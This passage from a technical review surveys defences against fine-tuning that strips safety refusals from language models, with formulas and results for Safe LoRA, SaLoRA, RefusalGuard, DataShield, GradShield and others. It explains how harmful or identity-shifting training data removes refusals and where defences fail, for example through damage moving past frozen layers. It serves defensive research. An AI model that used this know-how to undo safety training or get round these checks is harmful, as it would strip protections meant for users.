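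The size of the probe, β, had no clear effect on the harmful score. Wu and colleagues tested three values of β with each of three learning rates, and the scores ranged from 20.4% to 25.5%. In theory, each update should become safer as β increases, at least while the probe is small. But raising β from 0.02 to 0.1 increased the harmful score at two of the three learning rates. As β goes to zero, SAP should approach plain fine-tuning, which scored 33.1%, yet even the smallest β tested gave scores far below that. Tests with much smaller values would show where the benefit begins.

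Wu and colleagues tested SAP with LoRA matrices of rank 8, 16 and 32, where a higher rank gives the user's fine-tuning more parameters to train. At each rank, SAP lowered the harmful score by 10 to 12 points compared with plain fine-tuning.

An adaptive version of SAP increases β in layers where the useful and harmful gradients overlap more. It lowered the average harmful score from 23.07% to 21.77%. This fits the overlap explanation, but the drop could also come from using larger probes, since the method multiplies β by one plus the cosine between the gradients, which mostly enlarges the probe wherever the cosine is positive. Comparing it with an equal increase in every layer would show whether measuring the overlap helped.

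### Cost

SAP computes several gradients at each training step, while plain fine-tuning computes one. On Llama2-7B, a batch took 1.09 seconds instead of 0.38. Batches took 2.5 times as long on Llama2-13B, and 2.3 times as long on a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model when all its weights were trained. Memory use rose by less than 2% in each case. As with Lisa, the provider must repeat this extra computation for every user.

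Wu and colleagues also compared the methods over roughly equal training time, giving SAP five epochs and the others fifteen. SAP still had the lowest harmful score and the best task performance, and its harmful score after two epochs matched Lisa's after six. Matching training time makes the comparison fair on compute but less fair on safety, because the other methods made three times as many passes through the user's data, so their models' refusals had more chance to weaken.

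## Protecting safety-related parameters: Safe LoRA, SaLoRA and frozen layers

SAP calculates a new safety direction at every training step. Other defences work out only once which parts of a model matter for refusals, then limit how much the user's training can change them. Safe LoRA needs no examples to identify these parts, and SaLoRA needs a few hundred refusal examples. The limits apply whatever the user's data contain, so a benign dataset doesn't remove the signal. These defences fail on benign data if they protect the wrong part of the model, or if the right part changes during training.

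### Safe LoRA

Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, start from two versions of one model, such as Meta's Llama-2-7B and the chat model Meta made from it. For each layer, they subtract the unaligned weights from the aligned ones:

V = W_aligned − W_unaligned

They assume that V captures the direction of safety training. Once the user's fine-tuning has finished, they project the LoRA update ΔW onto V:

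ΔW′ = ĈΔW, where Ĉ = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ

Projecting every layer would reduce accuracy on the user's task too much. Safe LoRA therefore replaces the update ΔW with its projection ΔW′ only in layers where the cosine similarity between the two falls below a threshold τ. A good balance of safety and accuracy required projecting about 11% of the layers in Llama-2-7B-Chat and up to 35% in Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

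Hsu and colleagues also built V from a chat model they had made unsafe with a few harmful examples, and the results were almost the same as with Meta's base model. The projection needs no examples, but choosing τ takes some safety data because the provider has to try several values and test each model on harmful requests. *SafeMERGE* (2025), which reran Safe LoRA on Llama and Qwen models, searched τ values from 0.1 to 1.0.

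V also contains changes that aren't about safety. Turning a base model into a chat model teaches it to follow instructions and hold a conversation, and subtracting the weights doesn't separate these changes from the ones that produce refusals.

The formula for Ĉ has a further problem in Llama-2-7B, where the weight matrices that Safe LoRA edits are square. For a square V, either the inverse in the formula doesn't exist or Ĉ is the identity matrix, which leaves every update unchanged. Yet a model trained on 100 harmful examples and then corrected with Ĉ scored only 1.18 for harmfulness on a scale from 1 to 5, so the correction apparently did change the update. Rounding or an approximate inverse could explain this.

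Hsu and colleagues also propose a version that takes about 1/250 of the time to compute:

C = VVᵀ / ‖V‖

Here ‖V‖ is the square root of the sum of V's squared entries. C rescales each direction by how much alignment changed it, so it is not a true projection. Suppose V is a 2 × 2 matrix with 0.4 and 0.3 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Then ‖V‖ is 0.5, and C multiplies the first direction by 0.32 and the second by 0.18. An update of (2, 1) becomes (0.64, 0.18), which is about 30% of its original length. Some of the safety benefit could therefore come from making the update smaller rather than from keeping its safe part.

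*Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (Lee, Lee et al., 2026) checked this by comparing a projection like Safe LoRA's with shrinking the update to the same size. The projection restored refusals better after ordinary harmful fine-tuning, so V carries some information about safety. Against attackers who had adapted to defences that edit the update, shrinking worked just as well as the projection.

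After training on Alpaca, a benign dataset, the fast version had a harmfulness score of 1.05 and Ĉ had 1.06. After training on 100 harmful examples, the fast version scored 1.055. Its scores are similar on very different data, as one would expect from a rule that ignores the content of the user's dataset.

### SaLoRA

Li, Si and colleagues (2025) object in *SaLoRA* that Safe LoRA depends on well-chosen settings and can't work when the developer has not released the base model. Their own method locates safety in a model's activations and uses about 300 refusal examples.

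For each layer with weights W, they run these examples through the aligned model and collect the layer's inputs in a matrix X. They then find the few directions in which the outputs WX are largest (the top singular vectors) and store them as the columns of a matrix U. The safety module is

C = I − UUᵀ

where I is the identity matrix. Multiplying by C removes whatever lies along the directions in U. During fine-tuning, the layer's output for an input x becomes

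Wx + C(BA − B₀A₀)x

where B and A are the trainable LoRA matrices and B₀A₀ is their starting value. The columns of U have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, so UᵀC = 0. The LoRA addition therefore has no component along the protected directions, for any input and at any point in training. Because C is part of the model's calculation, this holds for any optimiser, whereas AdamW can weaken the effect of SAP's probe.

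If the provider had no refusal examples, U would be empty, C would be the identity matrix, and the method would be ordinary LoRA with different starting values. If the provider used film reviews instead, C would still block some directions, but it would protect the model's handling of film reviews rather than its refusals.

The module makes the user's task harder to learn. To compensate, Li, Si and colleagues choose the starting values of B and A using a small part of the user's dataset. In their survey, Li and colleagues report that the module doubles the storage needed for each adapter, though this is still small next to the model. They also describe SaLoRA as balancing safety and accuracy better than Safe LoRA or Vaccine.

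Li, Si and colleagues offer a proof that benign training disturbs safety weights. If benign text activates those weights by more than γ, their overlap with the training gradient is greater than γ times the smallest singular value of the gradient at the layer's output. The bound means little when that singular value is zero or very small, which can happen. The proof also bounds only the size of the overlap, not its sign, so the gradient could be strengthening the safety weights.

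To support the argument, they trained simple classifiers on the original Llama-2-chat-7B's activations to distinguish harmful requests with safe answers from benign exchanges. After the model was fine-tuned with LoRA, the same classifiers' accuracy fell by more than 10% in each layer.

The model may still have been able to tell harmful requests from benign ones despite that fall. Lee and colleagues ran a similar test after harmful fine-tuning, and in most cases their classifier's accuracy at its original cut-off fell to 60% or less. But the classifier still ranked a random harmful request above a random benign one 75% to 99.5% of the time. The scores for both kinds of request had mostly shifted together, and moving the cut-off often restored much of the accuracy. This agrees with Guo and colleagues' view that a model can still recognise harmful requests after it stops refusing them.

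### Whether safety has a separate location

SaLoRA protects the directions in which harmful requests produce the largest outputs, without excluding those that ordinary requests also use. Some of the protected directions may therefore be used for language in general. Protecting them would restrict the user's task without making refusals safer, and could leave less room in U for directions that refusals depend on.

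Safety may separate more cleanly from other abilities when the developer trains it in with LoRA than when training adjusts all the weights. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) compared the main directions of safety training with those of the model's existing weights. The similarity was typically below 0.1 with LoRA and generally above 0.4 when training adjusted all the weights. A subspace defence should therefore work better on models whose safety training used LoRA.

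*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* cites a less encouraging result by Ponkshe and colleagues, who looked for safety-specific linear subspaces in the weights and found none that separated cleanly.

### A projection in two dimensions

Safe LoRA and SaLoRA both use projections, but they keep opposite parts of the update. Suppose a layer's output has two numbers and both methods identify the same safety direction, u = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. An update d splits into a part along u and a remainder:

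d = (u·d)u + [d − (u·d)u]

For d = (2, 1), u·d is 2. The part along u is (1.2, 1.6) and the remainder is (0.8, −0.6). Safe LoRA keeps the part along u when it projects a layer, while SaLoRA keeps the remainder. The cosine between d and the part along u is 0.89, so Safe LoRA would project this layer if τ were 0.9 and leave it unchanged if τ were 0.5.

| Update | Safe LoRA's projection | SaLoRA's projection |
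|---|---|---|
| (2, 1), a mixture | (1.2, 1.6) | (0.8, −0.6) |
| (0.8, −0.6), at right angles to u | (0, 0) | (0.8, −0.6) |
| (−0.6, −0.8), directly against u | (−0.6, −0.8) | (0, 0) |

The last row shows a weakness in the reasoning behind Safe LoRA. If u is the direction in which alignment moved the weights, an update of −u undoes alignment. This update lies entirely within the safety subspace, so a true projection onto that subspace leaves it unchanged. SaLoRA removes it completely, but would also remove an update of +u that made the model safer.

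Safe LoRA and SaLoRA would not find the same direction in practice, because Safe LoRA compares weights and SaLoRA examines activations. Safe LoRA assumes that changes are safe if they resemble those made by alignment, while SaLoRA assumes they are safe if they avoid the outputs that harmful requests produce. Either assumption could be wrong for changes learned from benign data.

### Safety neurons and frozen layers

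RSN-Tune trains individual neurons that respond to harmful requests. It excludes neurons that are also used for general tasks, which the related SN-Tune does not, so later benign training is less likely to disturb the neurons it trains. Both methods finish before the user's data arrive. Unlike SaLoRA, they don't constrain the user's update, so they depend on ordinary tasks not changing the chosen neurons.

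*TamperBench* tested RSN-Tune against deliberately harmful attacks, searching 40 settings for each attack. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, average harmfulness with RSN-Tune was within 0.04 of the undefended model's on a scale from 0 to 1. RSN-Tune was meant to limit damage from benign data, so these attacks don't test its main purpose.

Safely partial-parameter fine-tuning (SPPFT) protects whole layers. It looks for a run of middle layers in which an aligned model distinguishes malicious requests from ordinary ones, and keeps the weights in those layers fixed during fine-tuning. In Llama-2-7b-chat, for example, these are layers 6 to 14. The update is

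w ← w − ηM∇L(w)

where M replaces the gradient with zero in the protected layers and leaves it unchanged elsewhere. The user's data affect L but not M. According to Lee and colleagues, SPPFT's own tests used ordinary instructions and backdoor data, and it largely preserved refusals where full fine-tuning destroyed them.

| Method | How it finds what to protect | What it does to the user's update |
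|---|---|---|
| Safe LoRA | Aligned minus unaligned weights | Projects the finished update in some layers |
| SaLoRA | About 300 refusal examples | Blocks the protected directions throughout training |
| RSN-Tune | Harmful requests | Nothing; it trains the chosen neurons beforehand |
| SPPFT | Malicious and ordinary requests | Prevents any change to the chosen layers |

### Where the damage went when layers were frozen

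Lee and colleagues tested whether a layer that matters for refusals is also a good layer at which to defend them. They fine-tuned six aligned models on up to 100 harmful examples, which removed nearly all refusals. They then copied the original model's activations into the damaged model, one layer at a time, and recorded the earliest layer where this brought back at least half of the refusals that copying could restore. In Llama-3.1-8B, this was layer 15.

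Freezing the layers up to that point did not prevent the damage, as it should have if the damage were confined to them. Lee and colleagues froze the first 18 of Llama-3.1-8B's 32 layers (layers 0 to 17) and repeated the training with 100 harmful examples. The refusal rate still fell from over 90% to 1% or less, and the recovery point moved to layer 27 or 28. Freezing only layers 0 to 5 left the recovery point at layer 15, while freezing layers 0 to 23 moved it to layer 29 or 30. The other five models also lost their refusals, and their recovery points were above the frozen layers.

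Freezing the layers published by SPPFT did no better. On four models, refusal rates after harmful fine-tuning were between 0% and 19%, and freezing the same number of layers elsewhere in the model gave similar results.

The refusal rate overstates the failure somewhat. On all six models, a safety classifier rated fewer answers unsafe when the layers were frozen. In OLMo-2-13B, for example, the unsafe share was 89% to 95% without freezing and 23% to 63% with it. The share of answers rated safe despite containing no standard refusal rose from 7% to 30%, and two thirds of these answers included a legal or ethical warning.

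Freezing also worked when there was little harmful data. On Llama-3.1-8B, it preserved refusals after fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, but not on 25. When 5% of a mixed dataset was harmful, the model still refused 74% to 92% of the time and learned its task. When 15% was harmful, it refused only 8% to 14% of the time. Lee and colleagues conclude that freezing can protect a customer whose data are slightly contaminated by accident, but can't stop someone who chooses how much harmful data to include.

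None of this shows that the damage would also move to other layers during benign training. Harmful examples reward compliance directly, so if some layers are frozen, training still pushes the others towards compliance. Maths problems create no such pressure. With benign data, the bigger concern is that these methods may freeze the wrong layers. Guo and colleagues traced the damage from benign training to the last layers, which both SPPFT and the 18-layer freeze leave trainable.

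### RefusalGuard on benign tasks

Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, protect directions in the model's activations instead of weights or layers. They keep the original weights frozen and train small edits to the hidden embeddings at chosen layers. Before this training, they extract a few directions associated with refusal from the aligned model. If P projects onto those directions and δ is the change that an edit makes to an embedding, they minimise

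L + λ × average of ‖Pδ‖²

where L is the loss on the user's data and λ sets the strength of the penalty. SaLoRA blocks its protected directions completely, whereas RefusalGuard only makes it costly to use them.

RefusalGuard computes its penalty on the user's own text, so the penalty applies even if every example is a maths problem. Its effect can also extend to harmful requests, because each edit is a combination of a few learned directions. If those directions all lie outside the protected subspace, no input can produce an edit inside it.

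Asif and Amiri fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on three benign datasets. The table compares RefusalGuard with ordinary LoRA by attack success on harmful requests from AdvBench.

| Benign dataset | Attack success, LoRA | Attack success, RefusalGuard | Task accuracy, LoRA | Task accuracy, RefusalGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (maths) | 36.0% | 3.5% | 81.0% | 79.3% |
| MedQA (medicine) | 35.0% | 4.0% | 79.2% | 77.5% |
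| OpenOrca (general instructions) | 37.0% | 4.8% | 82.7% | 80.4% |

Unlike many of the benign tests of Vaccine and Booster, these runs did enough damage to test a defence. Assuming the model's attack success rate started near zero, RefusalGuard prevented about 90% of the damage from training on GSM8K and about 99% of the damage from training on ten harmful examples. In the harmful case, the attack success rate was 70.5% with LoRA and 0.85% with RefusalGuard. The protection was therefore almost as strong on benign data as on harmful data. Results on GSM8K were similar for Gemma-2-2B, where the attack success rate was 42% with LoRA and 5% with RefusalGuard, though accuracy fell further, from 78.0% to 74.3%.

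RefusalGuard differs from LoRA in two ways in this comparison, because it adds a penalty and trains edits to embeddings rather than additions to weights. A separate experiment on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct isolates the effect of the penalty. Attack success was 41% with the embedding edits alone (λ = 0) and 12% with the penalty at λ = 0.1, while the model's score on useful tasks fell only from 0.781 to 0.772. Most of the protection therefore seems to come from the penalty.

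This success on benign data fits the different-route explanation, which predicts that a defence will work there if it protects refusals directly. A shared direction is still possible, because a penalty on refusal-related changes would help in that case too.

### Can a fixed subspace protect a changing model?

SaLoRA and RefusalGuard both identify their directions in the aligned model before fine-tuning, so the directions may become out of date as fine-tuning changes the model.

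In SaLoRA, a layer's output could change along its protected directions even if the constraint held exactly in every layer. Suppose the LoRA addition in layer 10 changes that layer's output by δ, at right angles to every direction protected there. Layer 11 receives the altered input, and its original weights W turn δ into Wδ, which may lie along layer 11's own protected directions. The safety module in layer 11 can't prevent this, because it restricts only what that layer's LoRA matrices add.

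Springer and colleagues argue that curvature gradually turns a benign gradient towards sensitive directions, which raises a similar worry about defences that restrict updates. SaLoRA partly addresses this because its limit applies throughout training, so the LoRA addition can't build up along the directions in U even if the gradient turns towards them. The argument would still apply to sensitive directions that U missed, or that became sensitive later.

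Asif and Amiri found that the refusal directions move during fine-tuning. They extracted the directions again during training and measured the drift on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means the new directions are at right angles to the old. After 1,000 steps without RefusalGuard's penalty, the drift was 0.31 and attack success had risen from 7% to 41%. With the penalty, the drift was 0.11 and attack success reached 12%.

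RefusalGuard deliberately keeps the original directions fixed. Its paper argues that if the defence updated them during training, the target could drift away from the aligned model's. The smaller drift under RefusalGuard supports this choice, because an effective constraint also reduces the drift that would make the fixed directions out of date. But some drift remained and refusals still weakened slightly, so the argument only partly answers the concern about outdated directions.

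SAP doesn't have to assume that refusal behaviour stays in a fixed subspace, but it needs extra computation that fixed-subspace methods mostly avoid.

### Removing harmful weights before benign training

*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* takes the opposite approach to protecting refusals. It locates the weights that help a model to write harmful answers and sets them to zero. The researchers give each weight wᵢ a score based on the loss h on harmful examples:

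scoreᵢ = wᵢ × ∂h/∂wᵢ

Setting wᵢ to zero changes h by about −scoreᵢ, so removing a weight with a strongly negative score would make harmful answers less likely. The researchers removed the weights with the most negative scores, except those that also mattered for Alpaca. They removed between 0.0005% and 0.001% of the model's weights, or about 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion.

Unlike SaLoRA, this method needs harmful answers, but only once, before fine-tuning, and they need not match the later test closely. Selecting weights using examples of one kind of harm, such as malware, also reduced other kinds, such as hate speech. Refusal was traceable to a short run of layers, but the ability to write harmful answers was spread more widely, so freezing a few layers would not isolate it.

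They then fine-tuned the original and pruned models on Dolly, a benign dataset, for one epoch. The table shows each model's harmfulness after this training, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | Original, after Dolly | Pruned, after Dolly | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.300 | 0.036 | 88% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 0.204 | 0.083 | 59% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 0.224 | 0.153 | 32% |

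Harmful reference data clearly helped on a benign dataset here. This result is evidence against the claim that such reference data provide a signal only when the user's dataset contains harmful examples. It also supports Rosati and colleagues' argument that harmful answers depend on a shared mechanism.

The benefit was much smaller in the largest model. Size may not be the reason, since the researchers chose separately for each model how many weights to remove, and they advise against reading much into such differences. With three runs per model, the results for Qwen2.5-32B also varied by about 0.03 to 0.04, around half the gap between its two scores.

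Extra caution may explain some of the benefit, but it can't explain all of it. The pruned models refused more often than the originals, including on harmless questions about personal finance, so they may have had more refusals to lose. But when the researchers prevented the models from refusing, harmful answers were still much rarer after pruning.

Pruning did not remove the models' knowledge. The pruned models could still explain why a request was harmful, and fine-tuning them on 30 harmful examples largely restored their ability to answer such requests. The researchers describe their results as insight, not as a defence ready for use.

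## Defences that score the user's own examples

Pruning and the other defences above get any harmful examples they need from the provider. Another group looks for harm in the user's own dataset and limits its effect on training. Two of these defences, Antibody and SafeGrad, still change training on benign data, even though the missing-signal problem should be worst for this group. A third, the null-space gate, mostly leaves training on such data unchanged. DataShield and GradShield avoid the problem by scoring examples on the damage they might do, whether or not their content is harmful.

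### Antibody's weights

Plain fine-tuning gives every example in a batch the same weight. *Antibody* gives less weight to an example if the model considers a refusal likely. For a request xᵢ with the user's answer aᵢ, the score is

rᵢ = log p(aᵢ | xᵢ) − log p(refusal | xᵢ)

where the refusal is a stock sentence such as "I cannot fulfill your request". The scores in a batch of B examples then become weights that add up to 1:

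wᵢ = exp(rᵢ) / (exp(r₁) + … + exp(r_B))

An aligned model assigns higher probability to refusals of harmful requests than to compliant answers, so harmful examples get low scores. Antibody recalculates the scores at every step and multiplies each example's gradient by its weight. It needs no reference data at this stage.

The scores are useful only while the model still prefers to refuse. To strengthen that preference, the provider uses harmful examples during alignment and adds two terms to the training loss. The first is Booster's penalty, with a strength that adapts at each step. The second trains the model to give stock refusals even after a simulated step of harmful fine-tuning. Without harmful examples, the first term disappears and the second becomes ordinary refusal training.

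The table shows the weights for three invented batches of five examples. Plain fine-tuning would give every example a weight of 0.200.

| Batch | Scores | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Four benign examples, then one harmful | 3.2, 3.1, 3.0, 2.9, −2.0 | 0.288, 0.261, 0.236, 0.213, 0.002 |
| Five benign examples with similar scores | 3.2, 3.1, 3.0, 2.9, 2.8 | 0.242, 0.219, 0.198, 0.179, 0.162 |
| Five benign examples with varied scores | 5.0, 4.0, 3.0, 2.0, 1.0 | 0.636, 0.234, 0.086, 0.032, 0.012 |

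In the first batch, the harmful example has about a hundredth of its usual influence. Training on the second batch is close to plain fine-tuning, which *Antibody* describes as the ideal outcome for benign examples. In the third batch, one example supplies almost two thirds of the update even though none of the examples are harmful.

Adding the same number to every score leaves the weights unchanged, so the method only compares examples within a batch. If every example in a batch were harmful, the weights would still add up to 1.

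Real benign batches could be even more uneven than the third one. As written, the formula sums the log probabilities of all the tokens in an answer, so longer answers get lower scores. If each token has a probability of 0.6, a 100-token answer scores about 26 points lower than a 50-token answer, and the longer answer would get almost no weight. The paper's analysis assumes that answers have similar lengths.

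One of its experiments suggests that the weights were uneven across benign examples. The researchers fine-tuned a model on GSM8K maths problems with 20% harmful data. Adding the weights lowered the harmful score from 13.0% to 4.4%, but also lowered maths accuracy from 16.0% to 13.8%. Ignoring the harmful examples shouldn't make a model worse at maths, so some of the maths problems had probably lost influence too.

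Uneven weights might preserve the model's refusals by accident. They favour answers to which the model already assigns high probability. Such answers produce small gradients, so the model changes less, but it would also learn less of the user's task.

On clean GSM8K, the harmful score was 0.95% with Antibody and 2.05% with ordinary safety training followed by plain fine-tuning, a difference of about eight answers out of 699. With 20% harmful data, the scores were 1.24% and 23.94%. The clean result doesn't show that the weights helped, because the two models also had different alignment training and may not have been equally safe before fine-tuning. Lisa, which trains on refusal examples during fine-tuning, also scored 0.95% on clean data.

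*Antibody* gives a theoretical reason to expect benign training not to weaken refusals. Training on one example changes the loss on another only if the model processes them similarly, and harmful requests are unlike maths problems. This argument cannot hold for all benign data, because Qi and colleagues found that benign data can weaken refusals.

### SafeGrad's projection

Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGrad*, compare two gradients at every training step. One is the gradient g of the loss on the user's data. The other, a, is the gradient of a safety loss on the provider's own examples, by default 100 harmful requests with safe answers. If g·a is negative, a step that improves the user's task would make the safety loss worse. SafeGrad then removes the part of g that conflicts with a:

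g′ = g − (g·a / ‖a‖²) a

If there is no conflict, g′ equals g. Either way, the weights move against g′ + ρa, where ρ sets the strength of the safety term and defaults to 1.

Suppose the safety gradient is a = (0, 1). A user gradient of (3, −1) conflicts with it, so SafeGrad projects the user gradient to (3, 0), adds a, and follows (3, 1). A benign user gradient of (3, 0.1) doesn't conflict, so SafeGrad doesn't change it before adding a, and follows (3, 1.1). The second update still differs from plain fine-tuning because it includes the safety gradient.

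Yi and colleagues measured the cosine between the two gradients at different shares of harmful data. It was 0.02 with none, −0.05 with 25% and −0.16 with 100%. Benign data therefore produced no conflict to remove on average, though individual batches might still have conflicted slightly.

SafeGrad's safety term doesn't depend on the user's data being harmful. It uses KL divergence to measure how far the model's predicted probabilities on the provider's examples have moved from those of the original model. At the first step the two models are identical, so the safety loss and its gradient are zero and SafeGrad starts as plain fine-tuning. If benign training later changes how the model responds to harmful requests, the safety gradient grows and pushes the model back toward its original responses. As with SAP, this signal comes from the provider's data, but SafeGrad needs only safe answers.

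The published harmful scores start at 5% harmful data, so they don't include a test on purely benign data. The table shows percentage scores for Gemma-3-4B after training on SST2.

| Harmful share of the user's data | Plain fine-tuning | SafeInstr | SafeGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 34.9 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| 10% | 51.0 | 16.7 | 3.9 |
| 25% | 53.8 | 37.5 | 4.2 |

SafeInstr, which mixes refusal examples into the user's data, did as well as SafeGrad when 5% of the data was harmful. SafeGrad did better only as the harmful share rose. This suggests that with no harmful data, SafeGrad's projection would add little beyond what refusal examples already provide.

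SafeGrad's results also depend on the choice of safety loss. With 20% harmful data, its harmful score was 4.4% with KL divergence and 11.7% with an ordinary loss on refusals. Testing KL divergence without the projection would show how much each contributes. On a benign dataset that weakens refusals, KL divergence might provide most of the protection.

### The null-space gate

In *Gradient Immunity* (August 2026), Huang, Zeng and colleagues proposed completely blocking the gradients from harmful examples. Their method is for open models, which users train themselves. It assumes the provider can lock a small part of the model so that users can't easily remove or retrain that part.

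The locked part sits after the model's last transformer layer. To build it, the provider runs up to about 100 harmful examples through the model and finds directions in which their hidden embeddings have almost no component. These directions form the null space. A matrix W keeps only the part of an embedding h that lies in the null space, and the ratio

r(h) = ‖hW‖ / ‖h‖

measures how large that part is. Harmful examples should have low ratios, while ordinary text should have higher ones. If r(h) is at or below a threshold τ, the gate replaces the gradient with zero before it reaches the earlier layers. Otherwise the gradient passes through.

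For example, suppose embeddings have three numbers and harmful examples have nonzero values only in the first two. W then keeps only the third. The embedding (3, 4, 0) has a ratio of 0, so the gate blocks its gradient. The embedding (3, 0, 4) has a ratio of 0.8 and trains normally if τ is 0.1.

The exact version of the method needs no threshold. A special layer multiplies each embedding by hWhᵀ, and a second layer reverses the change so that the model's output stays the same. Every term in the first layer's gradient contains hW, so the gradient vanishes when hW is zero. Real embeddings don't give exact zeros once there are more than a few dozen harmful examples, so the practical version uses a threshold.

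The gate is meant to have no effect on benign examples. If they all pass, training is the same as plain fine-tuning, including any damage to the model's refusals. With the strictest threshold, which blocks every harmful reference example, all the safe examples passed in four of six combinations of model and dataset. In the other two, which used BeaverTails, the gate blocked 21% and 31% of them.

In all six combinations, harmful fine-tuning left the attack success rate unchanged. For example, Llama-3.1-8B stayed at 3.5% on BeaverTails, while the undefended model rose to 78%. But this result follows almost automatically from the setup, because the threshold covered all the attacker's examples and the attack trained only layers before the gate, so no gradient reached the weights being trained. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that harmful examples outside the protected region can pass, and that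 large enough updates from them can break the gate.

They also checked whether benign training would stop the gate from distinguishing harmful examples from safe ones. They trained the last five transformer layers on Alpaca for four epochs and repeatedly retuned the threshold to block 95% of the harmful examples. At least 95% of safe examples still passed in five of the six combinations, and more than 75% passed in the sixth.

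The two kinds of example remained separable, but the threshold needed to separate them shifted noticeably early in training. A released model would have to keep its original threshold. The experiment didn't measure refusals. These can weaken while a model still recognises harmful requests, so the gate could keep working even as benign training made the model less safe.

### DataShield: filtering by compliance

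A moderation model can't reliably identify which benign examples are safe to train on. Zhang and colleagues used Llama Guard to rank benign examples by their probability of being unsafe, then trained models on the 1,000 it rated safest. For Llama-3-8B on Alpaca, the attack success rate was 18.8%, compared with 36.8% for 1,000 random examples. On Dolly, though, training on the examples rated safest harmed safety more than training on random ones in all three models tested.

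DataShield instead scores examples along the compliance direction described earlier. It finds this direction from 100 harmful requests, each paired with a harmful answer and a refusal. The score estimates how much further the dataset's answer lies in that direction than the model's own answer would. The provider removes the examples with the highest scores before training.

Zhang and colleagues tested the filter on 10,000 benign examples from Alpaca or Dolly, removing the 20% with the highest scores. They tested SEAL on the same task. The table shows attack success rates, in per cent, on DirectHarm4, a set of direct harmful requests. R is the share of the damage that DataShield prevented.

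| Model and dataset | Before training | No filter | SEAL | DataShield | R for DataShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, Alpaca | 11.0 | 61.8 | 42.5 | 32.5 | 0.58 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Dolly | 11.0 | 80.5 | 53.8 | 47.0 | 0.48 |
| Llama-3-8B, Alpaca | 12.8 | 23.8 | 16.3 | 14.3 | 0.86 |
| Llama-3-8B, Dolly | 12.8 | 79.0 | 66.8 | 60.0 | 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Alpaca | 9.5 | 61.8 | 43.8 | 26.8 | 0.67 |
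| Qwen2.5-7B, Dolly | 9.5 | 78.5 | 55.3 | 51.3 | 0.39 |

These runs did a lot of damage, unlike the clean runs for Antibody, so they can show whether the defences work. Both filters helped in every case. Training on fewer examples can't explain most of the benefit, because GradSafe, another scoring method, also removed 20% of the examples and lowered the rate for Llama-3.1-8B on Alpaca only from 61.8% to 58.3%.

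Scoring the user's examples can therefore provide a signal even when none of them is harmful. SEAL is usually meant to give unsafe examples less weight, but it still prevented between 18% and 68% of the damage here.

DataShield prevented less than half of the damage in all three Dolly runs. Its scores may have missed some risky examples, or the damage may not come mainly from a small group of examples. Researchers disagree about the second explanation.

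A much stricter filter worked better. When Zhang and colleagues kept only the 1,000 examples with the lowest scores, Llama-3-8B's attack success rate after training on Alpaca was 1.5%, below its original 12.8%. A low score means the dataset's answer looks less compliant than the model's own, so these examples may have acted partly as refusal training. Testing the models on harmless requests would show whether they had become too cautious.

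### GradShield: filtering after a failed safety check

Before *GradShield* filters any examples, the provider fine-tunes on the whole dataset and tests the resulting model on harmful requests. If the model passes, the provider releases it, and the result is identical to plain fine-tuning. For most benign users, the test would therefore be the only extra step.

If the model fails, GradShield scores every example by how training on it would change the first word of the original model's answer to a harmful request. Refusals often begin with "I" and compliant answers with "Sure", so GradShield measures safety by the model's preference for "I" over "Sure". An example gets a high score if its gradient would reduce that preference.

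The score needs no harmful answers and only one harmful request. The choice of request made little difference, since scores based on one request correlated at 0.92 with the average from nine others. The safety check needs more requests, and the experiments used 100 from AdvBench.

GradShield then sets a threshold from the distribution of the scores. If the scores form two clear groups, it removes the examples in the higher group. If they form a single bell curve, it removes examples that score more than two standard deviations above the mean, which is about 2% of examples when the distribution is perfectly normal. The provider trains and tests the model again, adjusts the threshold if necessary, and rejects the job if no threshold gives a safe and useful model.

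The test closest to a benign one mixed 1,000 dialogue summaries with 100 identity-shifting examples like the obedient-agent conversations. Plain fine-tuning on this mix raised Llama-3.1-8B's attack success rate from zero to 75%. Filtering with Llama Guard reduced that to 53%, and GradShield reduced it to 1%. When the added examples were openly harmful, the rate was 98% with plain fine-tuning and again 1% with GradShield.

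The identity-shifting examples were very different from the dialogue summaries, so they should have been easy to separate. Ordinary instruction data may not contain such a distinct group. If its scores formed a single bell curve, GradShield's first round would remove only about 2% of the examples. Even removing 20% with DataShield left most of the damage from fine-tuning on Dolly.

In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned a model only on benign data and used it to score a mixed dataset. The filter still worked well, but the benign training had not visibly damaged the model, whose harmfulness stayed near 1 on a scale from 1 to 5. The model would probably have passed the first safety check without any filtering. Dolly would be a harder test, because it caused severe damage in the DataShield experiments without any openly harmful examples for the filter to find.

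## Whether benign updates move the model in a harmful direction

If benign training pushes the weights in partly the same direction as harmful training, a defence that makes harmful answers hard to learn should also reduce the damage from benign data. Several experiments have found this overlap on instruction data such as Dolly and Alpaca. But benign examples chosen to avoid the overlap still do most of the damage, and models that have stopped refusing can still recognise harmful requests.

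### Evidence for an overlap

Wu and colleagues, who designed SAP, fine-tuned Llama-2 on Alpaca and tracked its loss on harmful answers from the CircuitBreaker collection. That loss fell along with the loss on Alpaca, although the model never trained on the harmful answers. They also compared each layer's benign update with ∇s, SAP's direction towards less safe weights. The cosine was above 0.3 in many layers and at several stages of training. A cosine of 0.3 means that 30% of the length of a benign step lies along the harmful direction.

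The harmful loss may have fallen partly because the model was learning to answer instructions of any kind. Its loss on Alpaca fell from 19.28 to 6.06, and this general improvement would also have made well-formed answers to harmful requests more likely. Tracking the loss on an unrelated set of harmless answers would show how much of the fall in harmful loss was specific to harm.

Wu and colleagues measured this overlap in Llama-2, which fine-tuning on Alpaca harmed very little. Its harmful score rose by 2.2 points, less than the increases of 4.4 for Qwen2.5-7B and 8.2 for Vicuna-7B.

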